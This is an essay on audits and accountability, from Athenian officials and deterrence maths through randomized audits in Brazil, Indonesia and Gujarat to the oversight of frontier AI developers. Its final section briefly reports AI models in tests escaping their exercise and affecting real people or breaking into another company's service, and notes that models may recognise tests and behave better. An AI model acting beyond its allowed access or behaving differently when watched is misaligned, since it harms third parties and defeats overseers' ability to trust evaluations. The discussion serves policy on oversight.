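The treasurer first had to pass the dokimasia before a court of jurors. Aristotle records the questions for the nine archons, and other officials probably faced similar ones. The examiners asked who the candidate's parents and grandfathers were, and whether he had a family tomb and household shrines of Apollo and Zeus, and where. They also asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on campaign. He had to bring witnesses. Then the presiding official asked whether anyone wanted to accuse him, and the jurors voted even if nobody did, in case he had got rid of his accusers.

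The dokimasia tested whether a man was a citizen in good standing and included no questions about skill. After 403 BC it also tested loyalty, because the oligarchs known as the Thirty Tyrants had overthrown the democracy the year before. Mantitheus, whom opponents suspected of helping the Thirty, used his examination to defend his whole life. Suspicion did not always disqualify a candidate. Lane (2019), in *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond*, notes that Evandrus became archon in 382 BC although his accuser said he had served in the Thirty's Council and cavalry. A rejected candidate lost the post but suffered no other penalty.

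The new treasurers then took over the statue, the ornaments and the money from the old board, in front of the Council. Faraguna's *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* treats this yearly handover as a further stage of the audit. The new treasurers had reason to count carefully, since a year later they would have to account for anything missing.

The Council drew ten auditors by lot from its own members to check the officials' accounts in every prytany, or tenth of the year. Any private citizen could also report an official to the Council for breaking the law. According to *Auditing in the Athenian state of the golden age* (Costouros, 1978), the city sometimes sent auditors out without warning, mostly to check the pay of mercenaries, because a dishonest commander could claim wages for soldiers who did not exist.

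### The final audit

When his year ended, the treasurer submitted his accounts to a different board of ten auditors, who had ten assistants. All twenty were chosen by lot, and they had thirty days to finish. Until he passed, the treasurer could not leave the country, make a will, be adopted into another family or dedicate his property to a god. These restrictions kept him and his money within reach. Even an official who had handled no money had to file a statement that he had neither received nor spent any.

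The auditors compared the accounts with the decrees and documents in the Council's archive, then brought each official before a court, where they asked "Who wishes to prefer charges?" Anybody could bring a charge about any aspect of his conduct. The city needed these volunteers because the auditors had little time. If the roughly 1,200 councillors and other officials all left at about the same time, each of the ten auditors had about 120 men to audit in thirty days, or four a day. With the earlier checks to help them, they could add up figures at that speed, but they could hardly have investigated how each man had done his job.

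After the treasurer passed the audit, anyone with a complaint against him still had three days to bring it. Each tribe had an examiner, the euthynos, who sat with two assistants beside the statue of the tribe's hero during market hours. The complainant wrote his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought fitting on a whitened tablet. If the examiner found the complaint convincing, he passed a private grievance to the judges for that tribe and a public one to the magistrates who could put it before a court, where the jurors' verdict was final. Historians disagree about whether the examiner could also impose small fines himself.

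Athens carved some of its accounts in stone, where any literate citizen could check them. The Parthenon building accounts for 434 BC show that the commissioners received 25,000 drachmas from the treasurers of Athena, raised another 1,372 by selling gold, and paid the pediment sculptors 16,200.

### Penalties and the deterrence condition

If the jurors convicted an official of theft or taking bribes, he had to pay ten times the sum involved. If they convicted him of maladministration, he had to pay the amount of the damage, or double if he paid late.

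To see what the tenfold penalty does, suppose the treasurer steals a sum G, and q is the chance that someone detects the theft and a court convicts him. If he gets away with it, he is better off by G. If he is convicted, he pays 10G, which leaves him worse off by 9G. On average he gains

(1 − q) × G − q × 9G = G × (1 − 10q).

This is negative whenever q is more than one in ten. More generally, for any penalty P, wrongdoing does not pay when

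q × P > G.

The table applies this deterrence condition to the Athenian penalties, assuming in each case that the official's gain equaled the sum in question.

| Offence | Payment | Offence stops paying when the chance of conviction is above |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10 times the sum | 1 in 10 |
| Taking bribes | 10 times the sum | 1 in 10 |
| Maladministration, paid late | Twice the damage | 1 in 2 |
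| Maladministration, paid on time | The damage | Never, short of certainty |

The penalty in the last row is less lenient than it looks, because many of these officials had probably been careless and gained nothing. Those who could not pay also became debtors to the state and lost the right to sit on juries.

The repeated checks also helped. A treasurer who stole in the first prytany had to get false accounts past the Council's auditors ten times. If each check had an independent one in ten chance of exposing him, the auditors would catch him about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). With a 1 per cent chance at each check, they would still catch him almost one time in ten. But the checks were not independent, because a forged receipt that fooled the auditors once would probably fool them again. And a man who waited until the last prytany to steal faced only one check before his final audit.

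A tenfold fine also works only if the thief can pay it. A man with 2,000 drachmas who steals 1,000 has 3,000 to lose, so the real penalty is three times the theft, and stealing pays until the chance of conviction reaches one in three. This is a good reason to reserve a treasurer's post for rich men. The fine for bribery was also limited because it depended on the size of the bribe rather than the harm done. A general who accepted 1,000 drachmas to abandon a campaign owed 10,000, regardless of what the campaign had been worth.

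Modern governments have measured how well audits work by varying the chance of one, but nobody can do this for Athens. Conover, in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, sees evidence that Athens shifted over time towards less disruptive kinds of corruption, but does not claim to know how much there was. He also notes an objection to the calculation, that people who care only about gain would cooperate less than politicians actually do. An Athenian official also had to consider his reputation, since his accuser might be a neighbour.

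### How often officials faced trial

Hansen has claimed that the Athenians called their leaders to account more than any other people in history. The best figures concern generals. *So Mischievous a Beaste* (1985), a study of how Athens treated its politicians, reports them from Hansen's work on impeachment. Between 432 and 355 BC the city filled 770 generalships. The surviving sources identify 160 men who held about 300 of these, and 33 of the 160 faced impeachment. That is about one in five of the identified generals over their careers, and one impeachment about every two years.

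This figure may be too low, because many trials have left no record and Hansen counted only impeachments, which leaves out generals who were prosecuted in other ways. It may also be too high, because a famous trial is one of the things that gets a general into the sources, so the 160 known generals probably include more than their share of defendants. Generals were also unusual among officials, because they were elected, often served for years and could lose a war. The conviction rate for officials such as market commissioners and treasurers is unknown. Costouros cites Theocrines, who was fined 700 drachmas at his audit, but a few cases from 1,200 places a year are not enough to estimate a rate.

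Impeachment and audit were separate procedures, though one could lead to the other. Annabella Oranges has studied fifth-century impeachments that began with an objection at an audit. But the evidence for that century is thin. Carawan (1987), in *Eisangelia and Euthyna*, points out that only brief references survive to the political trials of its early decades. Historians still dispute how an impeachment began. Kucharski, in *How to Impeach in Classical Athens*, argues that the accuser began the process by speaking in the Assembly, and rejects a recent theory that he filed a written charge with a magistrate. Much of the surviving evidence about particular trials comes from courtroom speeches written to win the case.

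The speeches suggest that prosecutions greatly outnumbered convictions. The politician Aristophon reportedly faced 75 prosecutions for proposing illegal decrees, and his only recorded conviction, which led to a fine, is doubtful. He may have been boasting, but even a third of that number would have been a heavy burden, because an official who expected to be acquitted still had to prepare a defence and stand before several hundred jurors.

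### When the jury punished bad luck

The main Athenian law against bribery, as Conover explains, defined it as giving or receiving gifts "to the harm of the people", so gifts that did no harm were not bribes. Modern bribery laws depend instead on what the official intended. The Athenian definition fits the idea that an official's duty is to the public, but it also made it easy for jurors to mistake failure for crime by inferring a bribe from a bad result.

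In 424 BC, three generals came home from Sicily after the cities there had made peace with one another and no longer wanted Athenian help. The historian Thucydides reports that the Athenians exiled two and fined the third on the charge that they had taken bribes to leave when they could have conquered the island. Jennifer Roberts, whose 1982 book on Athenian accountability is broadly sympathetic to the city's severity, argues that the generals may have been to blame for reaching Sicily late. *So Mischievous a Beaste* replies that lateness, even if proved, would not justify a conviction for bribery.

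Eleven years later another Athenian army was in trouble outside Syracuse, in Sicily. One general, Demosthenes (not the later orator), wanted to leave while the fleet could still get away, but his colleague Nicias refused. According to Thucydides, Nicias said that the men who would try them at home had not seen the facts and would believe any clever speaker, and that the soldiers now begging to leave would be the first to accuse the generals of selling out. He said he would rather be killed by the enemy than unjustly executed by the Athenians. He eventually gave way, but when the army was ready to sail there was an eclipse of the moon, and he insisted on waiting again. The Syracusans destroyed the fleet, captured the army and killed both generals.

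Fear of trial was not Nicias's only reason for refusing to withdraw from Syracuse. He also believed that the city was running out of money, and Plutarch thought he was cautious by nature and that fear of the people made him more so. Thucydides had a personal stake in the subject, since he had spent twenty years in exile after failing to save Amphipolis. But his exile and the trial of 424 BC make Nicias's fear credible. In an earlier letter from Syracuse, Nicias had reported his difficulties frankly because he thought it safer to tell the Athenians the truth than to have them blame him later. The threat of a trial led him to report bad news early, while he could still ask for help, but later contributed to his refusal to withdraw.

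The worst case came in 406 BC, after Athens beat a Spartan fleet near the Arginusae islands. According to the defence speech in Xenophon's history, which Perseids has in English, the generals planned to leave 47 ships to rescue the crews of twelve wrecked vessels. A storm prevented the rescue, and many men drowned. The Council proposed that the Assembly judge all eight generals in one vote, with death as the penalty. Under the motion, which Perseids also gives, each tribe had one urn for guilty votes and another for not guilty. Socrates, who was on the Council's standing committee that day, refused to let the vote go ahead. The Assembly first accepted a proposal for separate trials, but after an objection it voted again and reversed its decision. It condemned all eight, and the city executed the six who had come home. eManual Alte Geschichte's *Übersetzung Der Arginusenprozess* includes Xenophon's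 remark that the Athenians soon repented. They then brought charges against the men who had misled them.

In a regular audit, a court would probably have heard the generals one at a time, but the Assembly removed that protection out of anger. An older story suggests that regular procedure could fail just as badly. The orator Antiphon says that in the mid-fifth century Athens condemned all ten treasurers of its alliance for embezzlement and executed nine before discovering how the money had really gone missing, in time to save the tenth. No one else records the episode, and some historians doubt it.

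Such trials can discourage officials from risks the city would want them to take. Suppose an attack has four chances in five of winning the city 100 talents and one chance in five of costing it 50. On average the city gains 70 talents, so it should want the attack. The general wins a crown if it succeeds and goes into exile if it fails. If exile is more than four times as bad for him as a crown is good, he will not attack.

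Audits can also lead officials to hide problems. Suppose an official finds that money has disappeared through no fault of his own. If he reports it, he has a 50 per cent chance of conviction. If he keeps quiet, there is a 30 per cent chance that the loss will come out, in which case the jurors will certainly convict him. If the penalty is the same either way, he is safer keeping quiet. If the penalty for a reported loss were a third as large, the expected penalty for reporting would be about 17 per cent of the full penalty, compared with 30 per cent for keeping quiet, so he would do better to report it. Similarly, a regulator that fined AI developers equally for reported and hidden flaws would give them a reason to hide dangerous flaws they discovered in models they had already released.

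Punishing officials for bad results is cruder than judging them on what they knew when they decided, but officials have a harder time talking their way out of it. To judge what officials knew, jurors have to find it out, often from the officials themselves, and an incompetent general can always claim that his information was bad.

Open prosecution made blackmail possible. Antiphon says that a man named Philocrates blackmailed officials when they presented their accounts. An innocent official might well pay, since a trial before several hundred strangers was risky even if his accounts were honest.

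### Jurors who answered to no one

The Assembly and the courts could fine, exile or kill an official for a mistake, but no one could punish citizens for how they voted. The social theorist Jon Elster calls these citizens an "unmoved mover". The political theorist Matthew Landauer argues in *Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy* that this immunity was central to the system and that scholars have treated it as a minor detail. Oligarchies also audited their officials, but in democratic audits large groups of ordinary citizens had the last word, used wide discretion and never had to explain their decisions.

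Athenians knew that jurors and voters in the Assembly were not held to account as officials were. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old juror boasts that he and his fellows "cannot be called to account" and that nobody else has this power. Thucydides writes that when news of the disaster in Sicily reached Athens, the people were furious with the speakers who had promoted the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves. They blamed the speakers again after executing generals who had commanded at the battle of Arginusae.

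Part of the justification for not auditing jurors was practical. Someone has to judge last, and if a second body had tried the jurors, a third would have had to try the second. Some Athenians also believed that a crowd judges better than any of its members, and others that the people were sovereign and so had no superior to answer to. Landauer thinks the most promising argument is that a juror was a private amateur with very little power. In a jury of 501, one man's vote decides the case only if the other 500 split evenly. If each juror is equally likely to vote either way, that happens about 4 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance of voting to convict, it happens about once in 800,000 trials. Punishing a man for a vote that hardly ever mattered seems pointless, and the secret ballot made it impossible.

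Landauer points out that jurors were very powerful as a group. Yet if a juror's vote almost never changed the result and he could not be punished for it, he had little selfish reason to listen carefully. An official had to answer for carelessly losing 50 drachmas, but 300 jurors who carelessly sent an innocent man to his death were paid and did not have to answer for it.

Defenders of Athens reply that jurors were under other kinds of pressure. Harris, a historian of Greek law, notes that the 6,000 men on the jury roll swore every year to vote according to the laws and decrees. Bystanders watched the trials and gossiped about the verdicts. A juror might also be an official the next year and face a jury himself, which gave him some reason to want fair ones. Equality by Lot's *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* (2014) reprints the abstract of an article in which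 Farid Abdel-Nour and Brad Cook argue that citizens were expected to justify their votes to an imagined authority. Landauer accepts that oaths and public opinion probably influenced jurors, but insists that these pressures differ in kind from a trial that can end in exile.

Like Athenian jurors, the members of a modern panel drawn by lot to judge an AI developer would never face re-election, and fining them for a bad verdict would put most people off serving. But the panel could publish its reasons, and a court could send a decision back if the reasons ignored the evidence. Athenian juries never gave reasons, because their members voted without discussion, and Athens allowed no review of their verdicts. Athenians regretted the sentence on the generals only after carrying it out.

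## Random audits, lay auditors and who pays the auditor

Athens audited every official who left office, but its auditors had little time for each. A state with thousands of local governments has even less time for each one. It can instead choose a few by lottery and audit them thoroughly.

A thorough audit of a few can deter more theft than a quick look at everyone. The chance that a thief is punished is the product of three smaller chances:

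q = a × d × s,

where a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit turns up proof, and s is the chance that somebody acts on the proof. Suppose a government can afford either a brief check of every town, which exposes a theft 2 per cent of the time, or a thorough inspection of one town in ten, which exposes it 60 per cent of the time. If punishment always follows, q is 2 per cent with the brief checks and 6 per cent with the thorough inspections. But a mayor who knows that the inspectors will not come can steal safely, so nobody should be able to predict the choice of towns.

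### Brazil's lottery of towns

Brazilian municipalities spend large federal grants on schools, clinics and sanitation, with little federal supervision. In 2003 the comptroller-general's office (CGU) began choosing which ones to audit by lottery. It started with 26, one in each state, and soon moved to 50 and then 60 at a time. Officials held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited the press, political parties and civic groups to watch, which made it hard for the government to single out its opponents. The lottery covered about 92 per cent of Brazil's 5,500 municipalities, excluding only the largest.

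The CGU sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for about ten days. They checked the accounts, inspected public works and heard residents' complaints. In one town in the state of Bahia, they found that the local government had paid R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor, which had no construction experience, had hired another firm to do the work for R$1.8 million and had given the mayor an apartment. The CGU sent its reports to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the town's own legislature, and released a summary to the media and online.

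The lottery also created a natural experiment, because the municipal elections of October 2004 fell between draws. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 205 first-term mayors whose towns the lottery picked before the election with 168 whose towns it picked afterwards. Chance alone decided which group a town was in, so the second group shows how voters treated similar mayors when they had no audit report.

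On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win again, a gap that chance could easily explain. But that average covers both clean and damaging reports. When a report listed two corrupt violations, it cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, from a base of about 40 per cent. Three violations cut it by almost 14 points. Local radio made the effect stronger. In towns with one station, two violations cut a mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17 points.

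These figures leave out 11 towns with more than five violations. When Ferraz and Finan included them and assumed that each violation had the same effect, the estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that voters punished corruption is reasonable but not overwhelming.

By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses the repeats to measure how an audit affects later conduct. In each round, it compares towns facing their first audit with towns that had already had one. Auditors found 8 per cent less corruption in the previously audited towns, but no less mismanagement, such as badly kept documents. A past audit also made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction 20 per cent more likely.

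The 8 per cent understates the programme's effect, because mayors in the comparison towns also knew they might be audited next. Avis and colleagues found that an audit in a neighbouring town cut corruption by 7.5 per cent where there was a local AM radio station, and had no detectable effect where there were no local media. They also describe a 2009 experiment in which the CGU told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. That raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, mayors could predict their audits. Corruption fell when a report came out just before an election, but the improvement faded in later rounds.

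A Brazilian mayor's chance of being audited during one term was still fairly low, ranging from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro. Even if every audit had exposed every theft, the deterrence condition would have required a penalty of about 12 times the gain in Minas Gerais and about four times the gain in Rio.

Mayors seem to have feared prosecutors more than voters. Avis and colleagues modelled mayors' choices mathematically and attributed 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal action. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a simpler comparison also supports this conclusion. Mayors in their second and final term, who could not run again, reduced corruption about as much as those in their first. Courts also convicted more mayors of misconduct, from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009, and barred them from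 office for at least five years.

### Certain audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when an audit is certain. His experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's annual budget. Normally a village had a 4 per cent chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In randomly chosen areas, the agency told villages before construction began that it would audit every project and present the findings at an open village meeting.

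Olken measured theft by estimating what each road had really cost and counting the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. To make the estimates, engineers dug ten holes in every finished road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears in normal construction. The gap averaged 27.7 per cent in villages without the certain audit and 19.2 per cent in villages with it.

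Almost a fifth of the money was therefore still missing when the chance of an audit was 100 per cent. The auditors were part of the explanation. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the study by a research network on poverty, notes that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Its administrative checks were still informative, since villages that scored well on them had less money missing by Olken's measure. The larger problem was a lack of proof. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but most of it was procedural, such as a ledger kept incorrectly or a missing receipt. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutors rarely charged village officials. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing money in those villages fell to about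 6 per cent.

Some officials may also have profited by hiring relatives. In villages that were certain to be audited, more of the officials' relatives got jobs on the road project, and the auditors did not check for family ties. Olken treats this as suggestive, since an official who wants a better road might also hire relatives he trusts.

The experiment also tested supervision by ordinary villagers. Officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, but few people went without an invitation, and the village head usually decided who got one. Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations in some villages, and in others it sent them with an anonymous comment form attached. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent but hardly changed how much money went missing on average. Less of the wage money disappeared, but materials, about three-quarters of the cost, went missing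 as before. Olken suggests that workers had a strong reason to check their own pay, while each villager could leave checking the materials to someone else. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out, because village leaders tended to give them to their supporters.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment. They found that the invitations and forms did reduce missing money in villages that were not certain to be audited, but had no effect in villages that were. They argue that people take less part in watching officials when they expect professionals to do it. If a government set up both a lay panel and a professional inspectorate for AI, the panel's members might also do less. That risk is smaller if they are paid and have a definite task, since the Indonesian villagers were volunteers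 who could stay at home.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The auditors in Brazil and Indonesia worked for the government. In private industry, companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat adopted that arrangement in 1996, when its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an audit firm to measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator.

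*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust from chimneys, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. Independent engineers who measured the same plants found 59 per cent over the limit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

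The old system already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. The rotation rule did little good because the next firm also needed the plant's business, and a reputation for leniency attracted customers.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They assigned about half to the new rules at random. These made four changes:

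1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of proper measurement.
3. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

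Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the rules changed how firms behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the variation between plants. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

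Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but all the auditors under the new rules started receiving it at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes support one another. Without rechecks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants could choose their auditors, lenient ones would still win customers, whatever the rechecks found. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

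The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers raised the money for the central fund. A permanent system would need lasting funding, such as a levy on the plants, and a regulator willing to defend the fee when industry asked for a cheaper audit.

### California's civil grand juries

Brazil, Indonesia and Gujarat relied on professional auditors, but California gives part of the work to amateurs, as Athens did. The state's civil grand juries investigate local government and date from the constitution of 1850, according to the California Grand Jurors' Association's *California's Civil Grand Juries*. Each of the 58 counties has a jury of 19 members who serve from July to June, according to Ungovr's *California Civil Grand Juries*.

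California Local's *2024 Civil Grand Jury Reports* explains that a panel of judges selects jurors from ordinary citizens who apply. Nobody sends out random invitations, so a jury consists of people who have the time and want to serve for a year. Even in counties that draw the final names by lot, the judges control who is in the pool.

A jury can investigate city and county governments, special districts (local bodies that run services such as water) and some non-profit corporations. It works under the authority of the county's Superior Court and has broad access to officials, employees and records. It then publishes findings and recommendations. According to Contra Costa Superior Court's *Grand Jury Reports*, elected officials must reply to the recommendations within 60 days and other public bodies within 90. The replies are public.

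State law also limits how vague the replies can be. *Background information for Civil Grand Jury Report* (2018), by OSVTAC, a San Francisco advisory committee on voting software, says officials must agree with each finding or explain why they disagree. For each recommendation, they can reply that they have carried it out, will do so by a stated time, need to analyze it further, or reject it. El Dorado County's *Reports and Responses* warns that failing to reply breaks the law.

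But a grand jury cannot make anyone follow its advice. Its one strong power is the "accusation", a formal charge of corrupt or wilful misconduct that can lead to an official's removal from office, and juries seldom use it. In most cases Californian jurors can only require an answer, whereas an Athenian auditor could bring an official before a court.

Officials often answer favourably. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2023) counted the replies to its 2021–22 reports. In 54 per cent, officials said they had carried out the recommendation or would do so. In 32 per cent they promised to consider it further within six months, and in 14 per cent they refused, mostly over a single report on affordable housing. These figures rely on the officials' own accounts, and officials may not keep their promises. Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway.

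Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley (2020), in *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017*, looked at a harder case, since prisoners have little political influence. They studied a decade of jury reports on poor conditions and mistreatment, and whether conditions then improved in a sample of counties. They concluded only that the juries could be an effective means of oversight. The effect is difficult to estimate more precisely because every county has a jury, leaving none without one for comparison.

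Grand juries therefore provide stronger evidence that amateurs can investigate than that their investigations change much. They suit matters that an intelligent outsider can understand by reading files and interviewing staff, such as whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised. A legal duty to respond to each finding would make awkward findings harder for the company to ignore.

### Five conditions for an effective audit

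The evidence from these systems points to five conditions:

- **Independent assignment:** someone other than the audited party chooses the auditor.
- **Independent pay:** the auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the audited party.
- **Rechecking:** somebody else repeats part of the auditor's work, without warning.
- **Publication:** people outside the audited body can read the results.
- **Someone able to punish:** a court, a regulator or the voters can act on what the auditor finds.

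| | Assignment | Pay | Rechecking | Publication | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant chose | Plant | Very little | To the regulator | Regulator, which distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random | Central fund | 20% of readings | To the regulator | Regulator |
| Brazil | Government | Government | Supervisors | Internet and media | Courts and voters |
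| Indonesia, certain audits | Government | Government | Only by Olken's team | Village meeting | Mostly voters and neighbours |
| California | Judges | County allowance | Later juries can follow up | Public reports | Voters, and rarely a court |

The evidence for independent assignment, independent pay and rechecking comes mainly from Gujarat, where all three were introduced together. The evidence for punishment is broader. Mayors in Brazil reduced corruption as prosecutions increased, village heads in Indonesia responded most to audits when an election was near, and the most polluting plants in Gujarat cut their pollution most.

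Publication is the least clearly essential of these conditions. In Gujarat the reports went to the regulator rather than the public, and pollution still fell. Publication matters most where punishment depends on voters, or where the regulator might fail to act on a bad report. It is also riskier in some fields. A town can put its road contracts online, but an auditor who found a way past an AI model's safeguards might have to publish the verdict and give the details only to a regulator.

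Choosing developers by lottery would make little sense in AI, because there are so few that a regulator could afford to audit them all every year. A lottery would be more useful for choosing which of a developer's claims to recheck. Suppose a company makes 50 checkable claims about the safety of a model, five of them false, and independent testers repeat the work behind ten that they draw at random. The chance that they draw at least one of the false claims is

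1 − C(45, 10) / C(50, 10),

or about 69 per cent. If only one claim is false, the chance is just 20 per cent. Random rechecks are therefore good at exposing a company that exaggerates often and poor at finding a single well-hidden fault. Testers should recheck the few claims on which many lives depend every time, and leave the lottery to choose among the rest.

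## How frontier AI developers are audited now

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier AI developers, but their laws depend mainly on what the companies report about themselves. Outside organisations also examine the most advanced models, mostly on terms they must negotiate with the developers.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a large developer breaks these rules or departs from its own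 framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes outside assessment optional. A developer's framework must cover its use of third parties, and its release report must explain how far they were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

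The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Companies must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code also requires them to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

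The European Commission can demand documents and appoint experts, including members of the scientific panel it set up in 2026, to evaluate a model. From August 2026, the EU AI Act lets it fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The size of the fine matters because of the deterrence condition. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion, and a regulator catches and punishes half of all violations. California's maximum fine would then deter only violations worth less than $500,000 to the company. The EU's maximum, $600 million for this developer, would deter violations worth up to $300 million. Skipping a month of tests to release a model earlier could easily be worth more than $500,000, though the company would also have to consider the damage to its reputation.

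Regulators also have to establish what a company promised. In early 2026, critics argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required for a new model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviewed them in July and concluded that they had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

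### Government testing by agreement

Government testers have more expertise than the offices that receive these reports. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. The tests therefore depend on the companies' consent, and a new administration can change their purpose.

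The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Both institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before the release was between two and three weeks. Some evaluators could use versions of the model without its safety filters, which can hide what a model knows.

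In August 2026 the British institute also published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off and access to the real internet left on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

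Private testers have made comparable mistakes. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured an exercise, which let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and break into another company's service. Auditors of dangerous systems therefore need supervision too.

Nolan also reports that the White House kept its framework for evaluating models private after going through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, which annoyed smaller developers. The government has good reason to hide test questions, because a company could train its model to pass them. But if the pass mark is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government has been lenient.

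A more basic limit is that these tests usually examine a nearly finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out the problem. A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and the model could do serious damage inside the company during that time. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

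### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, after news that its autonomous AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon set out conditions for such arrangements. Companies also signed a White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

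Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and began as the Alignment Research Center's testing team. Six of its staff received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

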